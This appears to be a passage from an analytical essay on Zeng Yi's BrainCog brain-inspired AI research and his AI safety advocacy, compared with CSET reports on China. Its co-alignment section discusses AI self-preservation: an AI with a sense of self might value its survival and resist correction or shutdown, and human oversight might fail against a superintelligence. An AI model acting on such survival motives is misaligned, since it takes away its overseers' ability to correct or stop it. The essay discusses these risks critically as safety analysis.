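The human model has fewer neurons than the macaque one. No map yet showed which way signals run between human brain areas, so the group made every link run in both directions. The model takes its 246 areas from an atlas made by CASIA's Brainnetome Center, so brain mapping did feed into the institute's other work, as Hannas and colleagues expected. But the results Zeng and colleagues present for the three brain models are pictures of neurons firing. None of the models performs a task, and the human one mainly shows that the software can run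 on a supercomputer.

BrainCog spans more than one of the three levels in the 2020 report. The fly and working-memory models are "strong" brain-inspired AI, since they derive a behaviour from a mathematical description of neural circuits. The whole-brain simulations are meant to do the same but have not yet reproduced any behaviour. In the AI half, the Flappy Bird network comes fairly close to the strong level. Many of the other networks are nearer the "weak" level, because they are standard deep-learning designs with spiking neurons in place of ordinary ones. The group relied on mainstream deep-learning methods for harder perception tasks, which weakens the case for seeing BrainCog as an alternative to the mainstream.

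### What the group means by general AI

BrainCog Lab states openly that its main objective is to create "Brain-inspired Artificial General Intelligence", with BrainCog as the means. In the 2022 paper, Zeng and colleagues write of cognitive functions "towards human level", and they take their guiding vision from the 2016 article by Zeng, Liu and Tan, which looked forward to machines that surpass people. These statements support Hannas's reading of Zeng even if general AI is taken to mean human-level AI.

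The group is pursuing this aim mainly through BORN, an AI system it is building on BrainCog. BrainCog Lab describes the ultimate vision for BORN as "living Artificial General Intelligence" that would be a moral member of a future society. It is hard to say what would count as achieving that. The nearer goal, a system that learns for itself and coordinates different cognitive functions to solve complex problems, is more definite.

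In the paper's demonstration of BORN, a humanoid robot classifies the emotion in a picture, chooses or composes a melody to match, and plays it on a piano. Zeng and colleagues do not report how often it classified the emotion correctly. The robot combines vision, memory and movement, which few AI systems did in 2022. But its designers chose the three steps and their order, and built a separate network for each. The demonstration does not show that the system could work out for itself how to combine its skills for a task nobody had planned, which the nearer goal requires.

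The AI networks were also tiny. One of the digit-recognition networks has three hidden layers of 800 neurons, or roughly 1.9 million connections. CASIA's Zidong Taichu has 100 billion parameters, about 50,000 times as many, and by 2025 the largest language models had trillions. The human brain simulation has 2.5 trillion connections, but the group set them from anatomical data and did not train them to do anything. Small networks are fine for testing an idea, and a more efficient design might need fewer connections. Still, none of the networks in the paper is a language model, and the results give little evidence of whether the approach would work near that scale.

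Zeng's team did not expect to achieve general AI soon. The "firmly believes" remark that Hannas and colleagues quote comes from an October 2022 article whose headline describes the team as determined to invest 20 years or more in building general brain-like AI. Hannas and colleagues present the remark among Chinese views of language models, but it appeared several weeks before ChatGPT, so it cannot show what Zeng thought of these models after they became popular.

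Brain-inspired research at CASIA has continued since then. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported in March that scientists from CASIA and Peking University had developed CATS Net, a neural network meant to form concepts from experience instead of relying on existing text, as language models do. The aim is close to BrainCog's, but CATS Net is a separate framework, so its results are not evidence that BrainCog has advanced.

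Zeng's own priorities may have shifted more than his laboratory's. BrainCog Lab's *Research Topics* lists brain-inspired artificial general intelligence first. Zeng's personal list, in the lab's *Research Interests*, begins with the safety, ethics and governance of AI. It places brain-inspired models third and does not include general AI.

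## Zeng Yi's statements on AI safety, set beside the reports

Zeng's public work on the dangers of AI began before the first CSET report. In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where he directed the ethics center, issued the Beijing AI Principles with CASIA, Peking University, Tsinghua University and others. Most of the 15 principles are general ones, such as doing good and controlling risks, but one calls for international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race", and another for continuing research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

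The principles were a joint document, so they are better evidence of what Beijing's AI institutions would accept than of Zeng's own views. His views are clearer in a 2020 article he wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and others. They argued that mistrust between East Asia and the West over AI ethics comes more from misunderstanding, and less from fundamental disagreement, than people suppose. In 2025 Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh chaired the launch of an international research network on AI governance, according to Beijing Normal University (2025).

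In 2023 Zeng signed two well-known warnings about AI. The first, in March, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, records his signature in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The second, a single sentence published in May, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted more than 370 signatories. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, lists Zeng as director of his brain-inspired AI laboratory, so he signed it as someone trying to build advanced AI.

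### The Security Council briefing

In July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI. Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, were the two outside experts who briefed it. The official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), contains Zeng's spoken words. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance published a slightly different written version as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023).

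Zeng argued that present AI systems, including chatbots, process information without understanding it, so people can't trust them as responsible agents and shouldn't let them make life-and-death decisions, negotiate between states or decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He also objected to chatbots using phrases like "I think", because there is no "I" in the model and such phrases mislead people. He wanted humans to have real control of weapons, which they don't have if the person in charge has too much information to follow.

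He then made a much stronger claim, that even near-term AI could cause human extinction, because it might exploit human weaknesses without knowing what life and death are. He did not explain how exploiting those weaknesses would lead to extinction. The closest he came was to warn, in the spoken version only, that AI negotiators might amplify deception and distrust between countries.

Zeng's long-term worry is that a superintelligence might understand people well and still have no reason to protect them. He told the Council that nobody had yet given it a practical reason to do so, and that finding a solution might take decades. He added that people may have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. In a March 2024 interview that MIRI quotes, he said a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. This may be why the treatment of other species matters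 to him, since people who disregard weaker creatures set a poor example for a stronger one. But it is far from obvious that an AI would follow our example, good or bad.

Language models have become much better at reasoning since 2023, so it is harder to dismiss them as tools that understand nothing. This weakens one of the two worries, but the long-term worry never depended on that dismissal, and it becomes more pressing as systems become more capable.

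### Calls for limits, 2023 to 2026

At the same meeting, the UN Secretary-General announced that he was convening an advisory board on AI. Zeng became a member, as Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* notes. In its final report, in September 2024, the board proposed an international scientific panel and regular talks between governments. It did not recommend an agency with inspection powers, but acknowledged that one might become necessary.

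Zeng went further in statements he signed with smaller groups of Chinese and Western scientists. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him as a signatory of three, from meetings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. The Oxford text, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, called for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and for governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research at a similar or higher rate. The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed "red lines", one of which was that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

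In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names two Chinese signatories, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu. It is less certain whether Zeng signed, but commentary on the call that week quoted him as saying that there was no solid scientific evidence or practical method to ensure that superintelligence would be safe.

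Zeng said almost the same in April 2026, on a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders. In July, the Chinese news site Guancha headlined a report on him with the claim that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction has always existed. That closely follows his words from 2023. Zeng has been consistent for three years, and none of these statements suggests that he thinks the problem is closer to being solved.

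### Co-alignment and the case for a machine self

Zeng does make a proposal, though, in *Redefining Superalignment* (2025), written with Feifei Zhao and other colleagues. Many researchers hope to control a very capable AI by having people check its work with help from weaker AI systems. Zeng and his co-authors doubt this will be enough once the AI is much more capable than its checkers, so they propose combining these checks with something inside the AI itself.

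The outer part of their scheme is oversight, in which automated systems would find and correct errors and people would keep the final decision. The inner part is meant to make the AI want to behave well. An AI with a sense of self could distinguish itself from others and reflect on its own conduct. It could then work out what other beings want and feel, and take human well-being into account without being told to. Zeng and his co-authors call the process "co-alignment" because people would adapt too, with humans and AI arriving at shared values through repeated interaction.

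Empathy is one answer to the problem Zeng put to the Security Council, because it might give a superintelligence a reason to protect people. He also wants to build a machine that really has a self, which is consistent with his complaint that chatbots only pretend to have one. But people would need a way to tell the two kinds of machine apart, and they could not rely on what a machine says, because chatbots can already produce the same sentences.

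The main objection is that a self may make AI more dangerous. A system that represents itself as continuing over time may come to value its own survival, which would give it a motive to resist being corrected or switched off. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI scientist, who also signed the Oxford statement, takes roughly the opposite approach to Zeng. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, argues that the danger comes from AI that pursues its own goals. They want to build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to act on it. The argument concerns AI agents in general, but it applies directly to Zeng's plan.

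Empathy does not obviously remove the danger, because understanding what someone feels is different from caring about it. A good torturer or fraudster has to understand a victim's feelings but doesn't care about them. The BrainCog experiments on self-recognition and on helping other agents tested only whether a system could predict, so they don't show whether it would care, which is the harder part of the claim. A better test would give an AI something to gain by harming people and little chance of being caught, then check whether it refrains more often with a model of itself than without one.

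Zeng and his co-authors can partly reply that people keep the final decision, so the AI's good character is not the only safeguard. But they also say human oversight may fail against a superintelligence. The AI's good character would then have to work without oversight, and it is the part of their approach with the least evidence behind it. They could also say that Bengio's system would offer little protection if someone turned it into an agent, and that some AI will have goals whatever Bengio builds. I find this reply stronger, but while it supports studying empathy in machines, it gives no reason to expect that empathy will work.

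### Do the research and the advocacy fit together?

Zeng and his co-authors evidently see no contradiction between advocating AI safety and pursuing general AI, since they think studying brains is how one would learn to build a self and empathy into AI. Hannas and colleagues also saw no contradiction in 2022, though they allowed that one might expect a safety advocate to oppose general AI.

Bengio's argument lends some support to that expectation. If the danger is AI with its own goals, a laboratory that hopes to create "living" AI is working on the dangerous kind, regardless of which safety statements its director signs. The results would also be hard to contain if the laboratory succeeded, because BrainCog is open-source and anyone could take the parts that make an AI more capable and leave out the empathy.

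For now the conflict is mostly theoretical. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter applied to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and BrainCog's small networks were far less powerful. A ban on superintelligence would allow AI at or below the human level but rule out the 2016 paper's eventual aim of going beyond it, at least until somebody had shown how to do so safely. Zeng can consistently hold both positions if he is prepared to stop at the human level. His statements on superintelligence suggest that he is, but his laboratory has never had to make that choice.

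### What 49 researchers told CSET

Between January and March 2020, Hannas and colleagues sent an online survey of 42 questions to 842 researchers to find out what Chinese scientists in general thought about safety. Of the researchers, 390 specialized in brain-inspired AI and 452 worked more generally in AI or neuroscience. Only 49 (5.8 percent) completed the survey, partly because it coincided with the Spring Festival and the outbreak of COVID-19.

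Of the 49, 47 (96 percent) agreed that the world needs international structures and agreements to keep next-generation AI safe. Seventy-four percent thought brain-inspired AI would someday lead to AGI, defined in the question as human-equivalent intelligence or better. The figure was 83 percent among the specialists and 64 percent among the others. Most of those who expected AGI thought it was more than ten years away.

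Selection bias is a bigger problem here than the small number of replies. Scientists willing to answer questions from an American security research centre are probably friendlier to international cooperation than those who ignored the email, and 86 percent of those who replied had studied or worked abroad. They could also say that agreements are needed without committing to anything. The survey shows that some Chinese researchers favoured cooperation on safety, but not that Chinese scientists "agree almost unanimously" on it.

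There is a worse problem with the question on concern. It asked respondents how much concern about AI safety there was in China as a whole, as far as they knew. The answers were:

| Level of concern in China | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 12% |
| Moderate | 63% | 80% |
| Significant | 4% | 8% |

Hannas and colleagues took this to show that the specialists had a "lesser concern with AI safety". But a specialist who worries a great deal about AI could truthfully answer that hardly anyone else in China does, and might be especially likely to notice. The difference in "none" answers is also small, about eight people against three. Later in the same report, Hannas and colleagues write of scientists who share "near universal concerns", so they use one small survey as evidence of both low and high concern.

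### The recommendations, and a scientist they overlooked

The 2020 recommendations are better than the survey behind them. Hannas and colleagues wanted governments to respond to Chinese interest in safety by genuinely trying to reach agreement. They were less confident that China's political leaders shared the concern, so they proposed identifying leading scientists who did, and who had either access to those leaders or enough standing to influence their own colleagues.

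Zeng was an obvious candidate for the recommendation, but the report never connects him with it. It lists him among 20 leading researchers, and his profile mentions his seat on the national AI governance committee but not his writing on ethics, although the Beijing principles were by then more than a year old. The 2022 report calls him a prominent safety advocate. In 2023, CSET profiled ten frequent authors and mentioned governance roles for Huang Tiejun, Wu Fei and Xu Bo, but described Zeng only as a modeller of brains.

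The omission affects a contrast CSET draws in a note to the 2023 report, between AI experts "predominantly in the United States and Europe" who supported a moratorium and Xi Jinping, who told the Politburo that April to attach importance to developing AGI. Zeng's signature on the March letter does not overturn the contrast, since "predominantly" allows for exceptions and Xi matters far more to Chinese policy than Zeng does. But a reader of the report would not learn that one of the ten scientists it profiles had publicly backed a pause.

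The doubt about China's leaders was reasonable in 2020, but their public language has since changed. MIRI quotes Xi as calling in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for AI to remain under human control. MIRI chose its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, and speeches commit a government to little. The firmest commitment in its collection is Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Zeng had also urged this at the UN, but there is no evidence that his advice influenced the agreement.

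### Where Zeng and Hannas differ

Hannas and Zeng both take general AI seriously, and neither claims to know how to make its most powerful forms safe. CSET wrote in 2023 that it had "no solution to AGI's existential challenges". Zeng cares about what kind of mind a general AI would be, while Hannas studies general AI chiefly as something China wants for strategic advantage. He would consider even a perfectly obedient Chinese superintelligence a serious threat.

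The reports and Zeng differ more on timing. In 2020 Hannas and colleagues thought China was unlikely to reach AGI soon, and by 2025 they were describing a race to it. Zeng's schedule is much slower. His team expected to spend 20 years or more on brain-like general AI, and he told the UN that the safety problem might take decades. If others reach superintelligence first by another route, his research will come too late to make it safe. Only a halt would give him the time he needs, so his support for one follows from his own estimate.

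Zeng has treated competition between states as a danger to avoid through the UN and contact between scientists. Hannas once held a fairly similar view. In 2022 he and his colleagues argued that good information about China would help prevent a needless arms race, like the one that followed false American fears of a Soviet lead in missiles. A year later CSET welcomed contact with Chinese scientists on safety and thought an unrestrained race risky. But it also warned about restrictions that only one country adopts and agreements that nobody can verify. The limits Zeng has supported would apply to everyone, so this warning is not really an objection to his position.

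Verification is the hardest of these issues, and Zeng did not mention it to the Security Council. He asked for a working group of experts and a central role for the UN. Clark, who spoke just before him, argued that regulation would fail without reliable ways to test AI systems. In 2020, Hannas and colleagues took "trust, but verify" as their motto and mentioned mutual inspections. By 2022 they saw little chance that China would allow inspections of its AI infrastructure, and relied on monitoring public sources instead.

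Monitoring can reveal that an institute has taken up a dangerous line of research, but it can't confirm that a government has kept a promise not to train a particular model in secret. The Venice statement that Zeng signed in 2024 addresses this gap by calling for research into methods that would let states check safety claims made by developers and perhaps by other states. By signing it, Zeng endorsed, at least in principle, the condition that Hannas sets for a safe agreement.
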